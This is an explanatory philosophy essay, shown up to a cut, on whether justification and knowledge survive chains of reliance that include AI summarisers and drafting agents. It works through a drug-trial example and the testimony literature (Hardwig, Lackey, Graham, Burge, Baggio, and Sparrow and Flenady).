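# How justification survives chains of reliance that include AI systems

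## What is a chain of reliance, and what does the person at its end need?

A chain of reliance is a series of people and AI systems in which each takes a claim from the one before and passes it on. Most of what anyone believes about medicine, history or distant countries came through several other people first. Now some of the links are AI systems that summarise, rewrite and recommend, and often a person looks only at the last version. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and reasonable belief, has a large literature on learning from what others report, called testimony, but philosophers wrote most of it with human speakers in mind. Applying it to mixed chains requires an account of what each link does to a claim, and of what the last person, the end user, needs in order to believe the claim reasonably.

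### A drug trial, five links and a patient

Suppose a trial finds that a drug lowers the risk of stroke in patients over 65. The researchers publish an article. An AI system summarises it, and an AI agent uses the summary to draft guidance for a clinic. A pharmacist edits the draft. A physician reads the guidance and tells a 70-year-old patient that the drug will lower their risk of stroke. The patient believes this without checking anything.

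| Link | Receives | Adds | Has no access to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial authors | Measurements from the trial | The analysis, the claim and its limits | What later links do with the article |
| AI summariser | The article, or parts of it | A selection and shorter wording | The trial data |
| AI drafting agent | The summary | A recommendation in the clinic's format | The article, unless the agent opens it |
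| Pharmacist | The draft guidance | Corrections, and knowledge of doses and interactions | Which sentences go back to the article |
| Physician | The edited guidance | A judgement that it fits this patient | The earlier drafts, and perhaps the fact that AI systems wrote them |

The authors are the originator because they base the claim on evidence, while everyone after them has only a report. Most of the problems arise from what is in the last column. A pharmacist can catch a wrong dose because pharmacists know doses, but a fluent sentence that misstates the trial's age limit looks just like a correct one. The claim shifts at the physician as well as at the AI systems. The trial found a lower risk across a group, but the physician told one person what the drug would do for them.

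### How an AI link produces its text

A language model is a program that continues text. Training on a very large body of writing sets billions of numbers inside the model. Given some input, the model uses these numbers to compute a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The output therefore depends on both the input and the training. If the article has "patients over 65" where most writing about stroke drugs has "adults at risk", the summary can contain either phrase, and a reader can't tell from the wording alone whether it came from the article or from training.

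A retrieval step makes the output depend less on training. Before the model writes, a search program ranks passages from a collection by how well they match the question and adds the best few to its input. This helps a good deal, but the search may return the article's abstract and miss the table of results by age, or return a version that the authors have since corrected.

An agent is a model running in a loop. Software carries out the actions that the model's output calls for, such as opening a file or sending a question to another model, and adds the results to the input for the next round. In the example, the drafting agent sends a question to the summariser, gets back a paragraph, and then uses that paragraph in place of the article. A well-designed agent might also open the article, but nothing guarantees that it will. In long tasks, the software also often condenses earlier material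 to keep the input within its size limit, so a condition that was present in round three may be gone by round thirty.

### Belief, justification and knowledge

To believe a claim is to take it to be true, as the patient does. Justification is what makes a belief reasonable or well founded, and many writers call it "warrant". It comes in degrees, and a false belief can be justified. If the trial result was a statistical fluke that every link reported honestly, the patient may have excellent justification for a false belief. Knowledge requires truth, but a belief that is true only by luck is not knowledge. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor, 2026) gives the example of someone who believes for no good reason that the number of stars is even and happens to be right.

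A belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. Edmund Gettier showed this in 1963 with cases in which a justified belief is true by accident. Such cases arise easily in chains of reliance. Suppose the summary describes a trial of some other drug, but a slip in the name produces a sentence that happens to be true of this one. The patient now has a true belief, and arguably a justified one, but it is true only by luck.

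If asked for reasons, the patient may have little to offer beyond "my doctor told me". Some philosophers think that can be enough, because the patient can have an "entitlement", a right to believe that does not depend on being able to state reasons. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, Tyler Burge takes a fairly lenient view of when hearers have this entitlement and reserves "justification" for hearers who are aware of having it.

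Having good grounds for a belief is also different from believing on those grounds. Turri's *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification* describes two jurors who have followed the same trial and have the same good reasons to think the defendant guilty. One believes it because of the evidence, the other because the defendant looks suspicious, and only the first knows it. The second juror's belief lacks what philosophers call the basing relation, which holds between a belief and a reason when the person holds the belief for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* lists causal accounts of this relation as the most common. Turri argues that basing a belief on good reasons is not enough to justify it either. In his example, a third juror reasons from all the right evidence but thinks it points to guilt only because of a tea-leaf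 reading, so the belief is not justified.

This matters at least as much in the middle of the chain as at the end. A pharmacist might have the trial article open on the desk and still approve the draft because it reads like competent guidance. In that case, the pharmacist has good grounds available but does not base the approval on them.

### Believing without the evidence

Nobody after the authors has the trial data, and the patient probably couldn't interpret it. Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that this is the normal condition of knowledge. In Hardwig's formula, B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe a claim, p. B's reasons concern A, particularly whether A has done the necessary inquiry. On Hardwig's view, they are not evidence for p, because the case for p gets no stronger when B learns that A has the evidence. A sound chain of such appeals must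 also end with someone who has that evidence, because people citing one another cannot establish that a drug prevents strokes.

The claim that B has no evidence for p is open to doubt. If cardiologists are usually right about heart drugs, a cardiologist's word that a drug works makes it more likely that it does, and most people would call that evidence. Hardwig anticipated this objection and replied that when another expert has evidence against p, only A's reasons count against that evidence. This reply is not obviously right, because a patient who learns that nine out of ten cardiologists favour a drug has surely learned something about whether it works. But most of Hardwig's argument needs only the weaker point that B's reasons depend on A's.

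Hardwig's main example was a physics article with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups then searched more than two million pictures and isolated 47 events of the kind they wanted. Hardwig wrote that many authors of such an article would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in it. A large drug trial is similar, so the originator in the example is a small network of people relying on each other. Hardwig thought that either a person can know something "vicariously", without possessing the evidence, or the community knows it and no single member does. Hardwig left the choice to the reader, and it is still disputed whether anyone in a chain has to know the claim.

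In 1991 Hardwig turned the formula into a principle of testimony: a hearer with good reasons to think that a speaker's belief is well supported thereby has good reasons to share it. According to Rolin's *Trust in Science*, Hardwig thought the hearer's reasons come mostly from the speaker's character, meaning honesty, competence, conscientiousness and a capacity for self-assessment. Incentives can help, but Hardwig thought no institutions were "people-proof". Two links in the drug example have no character in the ordinary sense, so the pharmacist needs other good reasons to accept their output, perhaps a record of how often it matches the articles.

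A person can also depend on a source without believing it. Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, distinguishes trusting a source, which involves assuming that it has good reasons for what it asserts, from relying on it, which involves assuming only that it can and tries to have them. A baseball manager relies on hitters who miss more often than they hit. Similarly, a patient might reasonably take the drug while believing only that the physician may well be right. Machery was writing about scientists, and "tries" is awkward when applied to software. Still, a chain of reliance in the broad sense serves both end users who believe what they hear and those who only act on it.

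### Evidence or reliability

Epistemologists disagree about what makes a belief justified. Evidentialists hold that a person is justified in believing a claim at a time if and only if the evidence they have at that time supports it (*Evidentialism*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). On this view, only what the believer has in mind counts, so the trial data do not directly justify the patient's belief. The patient's evidence is the physician's statement and whatever the patient knows about physicians.

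Reliabilists judge a belief by how it came about. Under Alvin Goldman's 1979 theory, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one whose results are mostly true. The required degree of reliability is vague, but presumably well over half the results must be true. When the process works on earlier beliefs, as inference does, those must be justified too. In 2010, Sanford Goldberg extended this kind of view to beliefs that depend on other people. If a speaker's belief falls just short of justification, he concludes, then the belief of a hearer who handles the report faultlessly is also unjustified, because its justification depends partly on the reliability of the speaker's thinking.

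Suppose two patients at different clinics hear the same sentence from equally qualified physicians and know the same things about medicine. At the first clinic, every link in the chain worked carefully from the right article. At the second, the summariser gets about half its summaries wrong and the pharmacist has stopped reading the drafts, but this time the sentence happens to be correct. An evidentialist who counts only what the patients have in mind would say they are equally justified. If reliability along the whole chain counts, only the first patient is justified, although neither could tell the difference. Beddor grants that some find this element of luck disconcerting.

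A reliabilist who counts only what happens in the patient's own head can avoid the result, since believing physicians generally produces true beliefs. But the reliabilist must then say which process is relevant. "Believing a physician" and "believing a physician who repeats this clinic's AI-drafted guidance" both describe what the second patient did, and they may have very different success rates. Reliabilists have no agreed solution to this difficulty, which is called the generality problem.

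The views can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose a third patient believes a leaflet without knowing where it came from, and the leaflet was produced by a highly reliable chain. A simple reliabilism applied to the whole chain seems to count this belief as justified. Evidentialism does not, and it looks right here. Laurence BonJour made the same kind of objection in 1980 with the example of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no reason to think he is one. Beddor is cautiously optimistic about theories that combine the two approaches. Some combination is hard to avoid for chains of reliance, because a patient can have good evidence when the chain is unreliable, and vice versa.

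### Reasons for doubt

Either sort of theory has to allow for defeaters, which are reasons that remove or weaken the justification for a belief. In a stock example, Alice sees a red vase in good light and believes that it is red. A friend then tells her that it is a white vase under red lamps. Alice's eyesight was fine, and the friend may be wrong, but she is no longer justified in believing that the vase is red. Much the same happens when a neighbour tells the patient that regulators have withdrawn the drug. If the pharmacist then explains that the neighbour has mixed up two drugs, the defeater is itself defeated and the justification comes back.

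Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker is reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, both sides require that the hearer have no undefeated defeater, meaning no unanswered reason for doubt. In a chain, though, the reason for doubt may appear only at an earlier link, as when the summary omits a warning in the article and the patient never learns of it.

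### Two separate questions

Whether the patient is justified is a separate question from whether each link has done its part. The literature on testimony similarly separates conditions on the person who receives a report from conditions on the person who gives it. The patient may be unjustified even when every link has done careful work, for example by believing the claim only because the pills are expensive, or by still believing it after the neighbour's warning without asking anyone. At the second clinic, by contrast, the patient did nothing unreasonable, but the pharmacist was unreasonable to stop reading the drafts.

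## Does anyone in the chain have to know the claim?

Suppose that knowing a fact requires believing it, and that language models have no beliefs. Then neither the AI summariser in the drug example nor the agent that drafts the guidance knows that the drug lowers the risk of stroke. Many philosophers have held that nobody can learn a fact from a speaker who does not know it. If they are right, and nobody further along has another source, then the pharmacist who relies on the draft, the physician who relies on the pharmacist, and the patient who relies on the physician cannot know this about the drug either, even if the claim is accurate at every step.

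### The strict principle and the chain principle

According to what can be called the strict principle, a hearer knows something through a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows it. Carter and Nickel, in *On Testimony and Transmission*, name Robert Audi and John McDowell as defenders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Burge's 1993 article "Content Preservation" under the strict principle, but Carter and Nickel read it as a defence of a weaker one.

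On this weaker version, the chain principle, the hearer knows the claim only if the first speaker in the chain knows it from a source other than testimony, such as observation or reasoning. Michael Dummett held this view in 1994. Paul Faulkner has defended a similar view, on which some earlier speaker must have known the claim.

Jennifer Lackey, a leading critic of both principles, compares the picture behind them to a bucket brigade, a line of people passing water to a fire. Nobody can pass on a full bucket without first holding one, and no water appears halfway along the line. The image fits the strict principle best, since one person without water leaves everyone further along with none. The chain principle requires only that somebody filled the bucket at the well. Defenders also compare testimony to memory. Nobody can remember a fact they never knew, and on this view testimony passes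 knowledge between people much as memory preserves it in one person over time.

If the strict principle is right, testimony can only transmit knowledge. The principle's critics think testimony can also generate knowledge, so that a hearer gains knowledge the speaker didn't have. The same question applies to justification, and the answer can differ. Audi thinks testimony can generate justification but can only transmit knowledge. On that view, the patient might be justified in believing the physician even if the AI links prevent the patient from knowing the claim.

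### Speakers who do not know what they pass on

Carter and Nickel begin with a simple case against the strict principle. Rupert has laryngitis and a laptop that will not connect to the wifi, so his eight-year-old son Ian phones the internet provider and repeats its instructions aloud without understanding them. Rupert fixes the connection, and he seems to have learned how from Ian, who never knew. The case does not count against the chain principle, because someone at the provider presumably did know.

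A defender of the strict principle can answer that Ian is more like an answering machine than a speaker, and that testimony requires someone who understands a claim and offers it to the hearer as true. This saves the principle by applying it to fewer cases. If an AI summariser is also like an answering machine (whether AI output is testimony is a separate dispute), then the pharmacist is in effect hearing from the trial authors. But the summariser selects and rewords, while Ian repeats whole sentences, so the pharmacist may read a sentence that no trial author wrote.

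The same answer does not work for Lackey's example of a creationist teacher. Stella teaches fourth grade and believes, on faith, that evolutionary theory is false. She also recognises that the scientific evidence overwhelmingly supports it, and thinks teachers should present what the evidence supports. After consulting reliable sources in the library, she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her and now seem to know the claim, but Stella does not know it because she does not believe it. Unlike Ian, she understands the claim and presents it with a teacher's authority.

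Lackey also has a medical version, which *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission* (Graham and Bachman 2019) catalogues with other such cases. A doctor understands that all the evidence is against a link between vaccines and autism. Then his own child is diagnosed with autism shortly after vaccination, and in his grief he stops believing that there is no link. When a patient asks, he still says there is none, because he thinks he has a duty to say what the evidence best supports. The patient seems to learn something true from a doctor who no longer believes it.

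These cases count against the strict principle but not against the chain principle. Biologists know that humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and Stella passes on what they know. Faulkner (2018) says in *Collective Testimony and Collective Knowledge* that knowledge can skip a link on its way down the chain. Graham (2006), in *Can Testimony Generate Knowledge?*, also thought that the schoolteacher case failed to refute the orthodox view, although he had offered counterexamples of his own. If knowledge can skip links, then in the drug example the trial authors know the claim and the patient may know it too, even though the AI summariser and agent between them don't.

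Lackey instead argues that the children know because Stella's words are reliable, not because they inherit knowledge from biologists they have never heard of. The two explanations can give different results only when nobody earlier in the chain knows the claim.

### When nobody in the chain believes it

In 2000 Graham proposed a case of this kind, in which a creationist teacher finds a fossil on a field trip and correctly tells the class that the extinct creature lived on that spot millions of years ago. Nobody knew this before, and the teacher does not believe it. Carter and Nickel worry that the teacher is not a practising scientist, so they add Bella, a creationist post-doc. Bella finds a hoard of fossils and writes a report stating that, by scientific standards, they prove that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Only Stella, a teacher, sees the report, and she tells her class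 the claim. Neither Bella nor Stella believes it, so the chain principle implies that the children do not know it, which seems wrong.

Defenders of the chain principle can resist this case in three ways. One is to argue that Stella already has the claim about human origins from people who know it, whatever Bella believes, because any introductory textbook contains it.

Another comes from Audi, who poses a dilemma. If the children rely on Stella's word alone, they do not know the claim, because Stella would teach whatever the school required, true or false, and they were lucky to hear a truth. If they also have reason to think the school's teachers teach only what is true, they do know it, but partly from this background information, so their knowledge is not purely testimonial.

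Sebastian Kletzl objected in 2011 that Stella's sentence about human origins is short for "according to the scientists, humans evolved from *Homo erectus*". Similarly, a lecturer on Plato's *Parmenides* may say "Parmenides held this" in one sentence and state the view outright in the next, but is reporting the dialogue throughout. Stella knows that the scientists say this, so on Kletzl's reading she knows what she asserts.

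Carter and Nickel designed their main case, Grant Scholars, to avoid all three. A theory predicts a particle that nobody has observed, and observing it would count heavily against a certain religious tenet. Three excellent physicists, A, B and C, accept the tenet and hold generous, unconditional research grants from a religious foundation. Each expects to show that the particle does not appear under ideal conditions. But A observes it and submits the result to *Nature*. The journal sends the paper to the two best-qualified referees, B and C. They repeat the experiment, confirm the result and recommend the paper, and Stella teaches the result in an elective physics class. A, B, C and Stella all still believe that the particle does not exist.

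Overdetermination doesn't help here, because the result is new and appears in no textbook. Carter and Nickel point out, against Audi, that Stella chooses the material for an elective course, so it is no longer true that she would teach anything the school required. They also borrow a reply from Graham. If background trust in a school makes a pupil's knowledge non-testimonial, then hardly anything pupils learn in class is testimonial, yet classroom learning is one of the clearest examples of testimonial knowledge.

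They have two replies to Kletzl. The first, which seems right, is that pupils in a physics class take the teacher to be saying that the particle exists, and the teacher knows they do and adds no qualification. The second is that even "according to A, the particle exists" is questionable, since A does not believe it. But A did assert it in print, and Kletzl needs only that. A better answer is that Kletzl's reading does not save the chain principle even if it is correct. Stella may well know that A reported the particle, but the pupils come to know that the particle exists, and nobody before them knew that.

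It may be hard to imagine three physicists replicating and publishing a result they do not believe, but Carter and Nickel argue that the pattern is more general, and they adapt an example from *The Brothers Karamazov*. In their version, Dmitri is guilty, but his fiancée Katerina, testifying in court, does not believe it. When a lawyer asks whether the evidence suggests that he did it, she says yes because she can see that the court will think so. A visitor who has just walked in can learn from her answer that the evidence points to Dmitri. In both examples, the speakers have the relevant information and speak where listeners expect expert or legal standards, but privately apply different standards.

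### Burge's change of position

In a 2013 postscript to "Content Preservation", Burge accepted that cases of this kind refute the chain principle as it stood. He held that the pupils' knowledge "resides, collectively, in the antecedent chain" even though no individual in that chain has it, so testimony does not create it from nothing. He thought that long proofs and scientific explanations often work like this, with no single person in control of the whole. The encyclopedia still counts the postscript as a defence of the chain principle, which is understandable because Burge still required the knowledge to be in the chain, even if no individual there has it.

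Faulkner restates the principle roughly as the claim that either someone earlier in the chain knows the claim from a source other than testimony, or the chain collectively does. He supports this with an example adapted from Edwin Hutchins's description of navigation on the USS *Palau* before GPS. A team of eight fixed the ship's position every three minutes on its way into port. Some took bearings on landmarks, one measured the depth, and a plotter drew the lines on a chart and compared the charted depth with the measured one. Faulkner imagines a paranoid plotter who believes that every depth measurement is wrong but follows the procedure anyway. The head of navigation can still learn the ship's position from this plotter. The fossil case works the same way, because the teacher correctly combines what the fossil looks like with what evolutionary theory implies about it. Faulkner says we would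 not be tempted to think that the pupils had learned anything if nobody knew evolutionary theory, or if the teacher did not know what the fossil looked like.

Carter and Nickel worry that Burge is dogmatic in requiring knowledge somewhere in a chain of people. Scientific instruments that give their readings in ordinary language can provide their users with knowledge, and nobody insists that the instruments know anything. Burge answers that this comparison leaves out the reason human testimony is reliable, which is its connection with rational capacities for understanding what others say.

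It is unclear how much of this dispute goes beyond the word "knowledge". Faulkner himself holds that there can be collective knowledge without a collective knower. If neither an individual nor a group has to believe the claim, the requirement seems to be about the evidence and how people handle it. Stephen Wright has proposed a principle closer to that. As Graham and Bachman describe it, the speaker must have a justification available for the claim and speak because of it, but need not believe the claim. Stella meets this condition. In terms of Turri's distinction, she has good grounds for a belief she does not hold.

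### What would be lost without transmission

Some philosophers think that transmission matters even if it does not account for every case. Greco (2015), in *What is Transmission?*, identifies several things that its defenders want to preserve. Transmission saves hearers the work of finding things out for themselves, so people can divide the labour and know far more than they could ever investigate. Many defenders also fear that without transmission, we would have to admit to knowing much less than we think we do.

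In one of Greco's examples, a doctor tells a patient that his lab results are negative. The patient believes it, and seems to know it, without checking. But if a used-car salesman tells a buyer that a car has never been in an accident, the buyer does not come to know it just by being told, even if it is true and the salesman knows it.

Greco explains the difference by asking what the exchange is for. A community has to acquire information from outside and then distribute it to the members who need it, and it makes sense to be stricter about acquisition than distribution. Greco compares this to a military base, which is harder to enter than to move around in. The doctor is distributing information, while the buyer is deciding whether to let some in. In Greco's terms, a speaker transmits knowledge when the speaker knows, the hearer believes on the speaker's word, and both meet the standards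 for distribution. A hearer who meets the stricter standards for acquisition can gain knowledge that testimony generates rather than transmits, and Greco notes that this leaves room for Lackey's and Graham's cases. So one can defend transmission in this sense without accepting the strict principle.

Critics may also be able to accommodate most of what Greco wants. If the patient can know because the doctor's words are reliable, as Lackey would say, the patient is also spared the work of diagnosis. Greco leaves open whether an existing theory, such as reliabilism, can explain how transmission spares the hearer such work.

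The clinic's draft guidance is hard to place in Greco's picture. The trial result has been through peer review, so the pharmacist might treat the draft as information already inside the base. But if the summariser has dropped the age limit, the draft now recommends the drug for all adults, and nobody checked that claim at the gate. A pharmacist who applies the relaxed standard would then be letting in a new claim while believing it was an old one.

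### The diagnostician without beliefs

In 2025, Baggio applied the argument to AI systems in *Counter-Closure Principles in the Age of Complex Software Systems*, arguing that a machine without beliefs can do what Stella does. Under a closure principle, someone who knows a premise and competently deduces a conclusion from it also knows the conclusion. Under a counter-closure principle, someone who knows a conclusion solely by inferring it from a premise must also know the premise. The strict principle has the same form as counter-closure, with reliance on a speaker in place of inference from a premise.

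Baggio thinks that the version for inference is false, and uses an example from Ted Warfield. Someone with a 7 p.m. meeting reads 2:58 on an expensive watch and concludes that they are not late. It is actually 2:57, so they do not know that it is 2:58, but they surely know that they are not late. Baggio explains that they could fall back on a nearby true premise, that it is about 2:58. Similarly, in a chain of reliance, a summary that gets the size of an effect slightly wrong might still leave the patient knowing that the drug lowers the risk, whereas a summary of the wrong drug's trial gives the patient no such premise to fall back on.

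Baggio's central case for testimony is HealthBot-X, an imaginary diagnostic system trained on medical literature and patient records. It detects patterns reliably but has no beliefs. Tom has had muscle weakness, chronic pain and episodes of paralysis for more than five years, and no specialist has found the cause. His partner enters his symptoms, MRI data and medical history into the system. Its output suggests stiff-person syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, and recommends tests, including one for anti-GAD antibodies. Tom's doctors review the output, form beliefs about his condition from it alone, and eventually confirm the diagnosis.

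According to Baggio, this case has the same structure as that of the creationist teacher. In both, a hearer has some basis for accepting the information a source conveys, forms a belief from it, and ends up with knowledge or understanding that the source lacked. The human and the machine could even swap roles. If HealthBot-X taught Stella's class, the pupils would still learn about evolution, and a human who could work through Tom's data as well as the system does could still help his doctors while disbelieving the conclusions. Baggio suggests that a source's competence depends on how well it fills its role in a system of reliable practices, not on whether it believes its own output.

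Baggio argues against the strict principle and sets aside principles about the first link. But if the diagnosis case works, it seems to count against the chain principle too, since nobody knew what was wrong with Tom before the system produced its output. HealthBot-X would then be an originator, more like Bella with her fossils than Stella with her library books. Baggio makes this claim himself, and offers AlphaFold as a stronger example, because Google DeepMind's system predicted protein structures that biologists had long been unable to work out. The summariser in the drug example is like Stella, since it works from an article whose authors already know the result.

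One objection is that such a system is a mere conduit. On this view, Stella's pupils really learn from the books she read, and Tom's doctors from the antibody test. Baggio has several replies, some adapted from Lackey. Whoever wrote the books might also have disbelieved the claims in them, and the books would still be good sources. Nobody learns anything from raw test data until someone interprets it, and a technician who distrusted modern medicine could still interpret it well. If a human who believed the diagnosis had suggested it, we would credit that person for what the doctors learned, so denying the system credit because it has no beliefs begs the question. Without the system's output, the doctors would probably never have ordered the test.

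The last of these replies establishes less than Baggio needs. A lucky guess can also lead a doctor to order the right test, and the doctor then knows the diagnosis from the test. Baggio answers that the system had already given the doctors some basic understanding before the results came back. That may be so, but the system's output was only that Tom *might* have the syndrome. Before the results, the doctors may have known that the syndrome was worth testing for, but it is much less clear that they knew he had it.

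### Choosing sources and answering for them

The comparison with Stella also leaves out some of what makes her a good source. She picked reliable books at the library. She can tell a good source from a bad one, and she keeps to the good ones because of her view of what teachers owe their pupils. If a pupil asks how anyone knows that humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, Stella can explain the evidence, or at least say where she read about it. If one of the books turned out to be a forgery, she would presumably stop using it.

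The way a language model produces text doesn't guarantee any of this. A retrieval step chooses sources in a sense, but the passage that best matches a question may come from a poor trial. A model can also produce a reference when a user asks for one, but that reference may not be the source of the original sentence. The summariser therefore falls somewhere between Ian and Stella. It does much more to the message than Ian does, so it can go wrong in more ways, and it lacks Stella's safeguards.

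Baggio could reply that none of this matters as long as the output is reliable. That is a fair reply on Lackey's view, since the pupils' knowledge depends on what Stella says and they never ask to see her books. But Baggio stipulates that HealthBot-X is reliable, whereas we know from Stella's story why she is reliable, which gives us some idea of how she would handle an unfamiliar topic or a retracted book. For a real system, someone has to test this, and good results on summaries of cardiology trials may not carry over to a trial with an unusual design. So the patient can probably know the claim without every link being answerable. Answerability is one way to keep a link reliable, and a link without it needs another, such as a pharmacist who opens the article.

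### Evidence and a reliable connection to it

In Grant Scholars, the pupils seem to learn about the particle although no physicist believes in it. If we remove the observation from the story, they learn nothing, even if everyone involved sincerely believes in the particle. Similarly, in a drug trial, the lead author might privately doubt the result out of loyalty to a rival theory, and the patient could still learn it if the data support it and the article reports them properly. If the authors invented the data, the patient would not learn the result, even if everyone later in the chain sincerely believed it.

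However, even if the person at the start of a chain has evidence for a claim and knows it, the person at the end may not know it. In another of Graham's cases, the military threatens every reporter in a small country into reporting that the president has died, whatever actually happens. One reporter, Adler, refuses to comply, witnesses the president's assassination and reports it truthfully. A passer-by happens to pick up Adler's paper from a stand full of others carrying the same story. Adler knows that the president has died, and the passer-by believes his report, but according to Graham the passer-by does not know it, because he could so easily have picked up another paper. A patient who happens to read the one careful summary among dozens of careless ones may be in the same position.

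A speaker can also know a claim and still be a poor source for it. Lackey describes a woman who truthfully reports seeing an orca, but who would have said so anyway to promote a whale-watching business. A physician who knows that a drug works, but would have recommended it regardless because of a payment from the manufacturer, is no better as a source. Graham and Bachman note that if such cases are sound, the hearer needs something more than the speaker's knowledge, and perhaps that further element is enough without it. For Lackey, the further element is the reliability of the speaker's statement. Graham locates it in the hearer's understanding of what the speaker said.

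In one of Lackey's cases, a woman named Bertha has had brain surgery and now mistakes nearly every deer for a horse, but nearly every time she does, she lies and says she saw a deer. She makes consistent errors about other animals too, and consistent lies cancel them out. On Lackey's view, a friend who hears about a deer from Bertha can know that there was one. If that is right, errors inside a chain don't prevent knowledge as long as they reliably cancel out. A single lucky cancellation would not be enough, like the one in which a slip turned a summary of another drug's trial into a true sentence about this one.

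Charlie Pelling describes a case that challenges the need for evidence. A nervous farmer hears a rustle in the bushes, assumes it is Randy, and shouts that Randy is trespassing. It is Randy, who hears the shout and believes it. The farmer had no good evidence, but Randy could hardly have been misled, because he would hear the shout only if he was on the farmer's land. Pelling concludes that Randy knows he is trespassing. Even if this is right, it depends on a special link between the truth of the claim and who is there to hear it. There is no such link for the patient, who would hear a guess about the drug whether or not the drug worked.

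For the patient to know that the drug lowers the risk of stroke, someone or something in the chain must have picked up evidence for it, and what the patient hears must depend reliably on that evidence, so that if the trial had found no benefit, the patient would very probably have heard something different. The evidence may be spread over many people, none of whom has all of it, and some links may have no beliefs at all. Burge would call this the chain's collective knowledge and Lackey would not, but both could agree that the patient has learned something.

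Justification is less demanding than knowledge in one respect, since the patient can be justified even if the trial result was a fluke. But on an evidentialist view, the patient also needs some reason to rely on the physician.

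## Can an AI system give testimony, and does the chain break if it cannot?

The patient, if asked why they believe the drug works, would naturally say that the physician told them. Philosophers disagree about what kind of reason this is. If the physician's statement is a reason because physicians are usually right about drugs, then a summariser that is usually right could supply one too. But some philosophers think that a person who tells you something gives you their word, which is different from giving you evidence. A language model may be unable to give its word, and the chain in the drug example would then have a gap between the trial authors and the pharmacist.

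### Giving one's word

The assurance view of testimony holds that a speaker's word is a special kind of reason. Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman both defended versions of it in 2005. For Moran, a speaker who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, and this gives the hearer a reason to believe it. Hinchman describes telling as an invitation to trust. Moran uses an example from the philosopher Paul Grice to show how telling differs from giving evidence. Suppose someone shows a man a photograph of his wife embracing another man. The photograph would be just as good a reason for suspicion if he had found it in the street. A drawing of the same scene gives him no reason for suspicion unless he takes the person who drew it to be telling him something.

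Lackey objects that eavesdroppers seem just as justified in believing a speaker as the people the speaker is addressing. In her example, a man overhears one colleague telling another that their boss is having an affair. Nobody has assured him of anything, but if he knows as much about the speaker as the intended hearer does, he seems equally justified in believing it. A defender of the assurance view can rightly answer that the eavesdropper has no right to complain if the story is false, but a right to complain is not obviously a reason to believe the story.

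Telling also involves intentions. Graham, in *Testimony as Speech Act, Testimony as Source*, builds on Grice's theory and describes telling as a handshake, in which the speaker offers a reason for a belief and the hearer accepts it. A patient would reason roughly like this: the physician wants me to believe that the drug works. An honest physician would want that only if they believed it themselves, and a competent one would believe it only for a reason, so there is a reason to believe it. Graham allows that the patient may reason this way quickly and without conscious thought. If language models have no intentions or beliefs, the pharmacist can't reason this way about the draft guidance, but can still infer that it probably matches the articles because the system's earlier drafts usually have.

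### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that machines cannot give testimony because nobody can hold them responsible for it. They start from Robert Brandom's account of assertion, in which asserting a claim commits the speaker to defending it with reasons and accepting what follows from it. Someone who says that an object is made wholly of copper must accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is made of aluminium. The commitments extend to behaviour, so a two-year-old who says the house is on fire but makes no move to grab a favourite toy and run does not really mean it.

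Most writers on AI ethics think that machines are not morally responsible for what they do. On Brandom's account, it follows that machines do not assert anything. Sparrow and Flenady say machines are not responsible because they lack expressive bodies, since nobody could tell whether something that looked like a filing cabinet was feeling remorse. They know this explanation is controversial, but say their argument would work as well with any other reason for denying that machines are responsible.

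They conclude that a machine's output is "evidentially worthless" until a human vouches for it.

This seems too strong, given one of Brandom's own examples. A parrot that reliably squawks "That is red" at red things asserts nothing, but Brandom accepts that we can infer from the squawk that something red is in front of the parrot. He thinks we can't use what the parrot said as a premise, because it has not made a claim. Sparrow and Flenady allow that people can form beliefs in this way by watching a machine over time, and add that those people are responsible for the beliefs. But then the squawk was already evidence, and it lacked only someone to take responsibility for it.

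Sparrow and Flenady also suggest that ChatGPT may lack the concept *red*, because it cannot stop at a red light and nobody can hold it responsible for failing to. A driverless car does stop at red lights, so their argument must depend mostly on the point about responsibility.

*AI assertion* seems to set a lower bar for the responsibility that assertion requires. It holds that an asserter must produce outputs that have the function of describing things, and that the agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it. Language models that have only been pretrained fail the first requirement. As for the second, a system does not obviously have to feel remorse to be sanctioned. A clinic could penalise a summariser by retraining or replacing it, although it is hard to say how this would differ from repairing a faulty scanner. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* presents a dilemma: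 either chatbots do not speak, or we need a broader notion of responsibility.

TsviBT's post on the forum LessWrong, *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), makes a related case about people who share generated text. TsviBT wants writers to stake some of their reputation on what they assert, so that readers can keep track of who is reliable, ask follow-up questions and trace a claim back to whoever first made it. TsviBT argues that generated text allows none of this, and that posters who haven't investigated its surprising claims don't know enough to share it, while those who have could write something better. TsviBT adds that even if language models turn out to have minds, their text is still not the poster's testimony.

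Some commenters thought the post overclaimed, for example by denying that language models carry out investigations. Another pointed out that nearly the same complaint applies to human ghostwriters. The most useful comment compares two imaginary posts. One is a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers. The other is a collection of Vietnam veterans' first-person accounts of human rights abuses. If an AI system turned out to have written both, the number would keep its value because anyone could verify it, but the accounts would be worthless.

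The claim about the stroke drug falls between the two. Nobody can verify it by arithmetic, but it doesn't depend on the summariser having witnessed anything. The pharmacist can compare it with the article, and if it matches, coming from a machine makes it no worse.

### Readings and sentences

If the draft is not testimony, perhaps the pharmacist should treat it as an instrument reading. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, follows Goldberg in defining an instrument-based belief as one a person forms by relying on an instrument's output, and a testimony-based belief as one formed by relying on another speaker's testimony.

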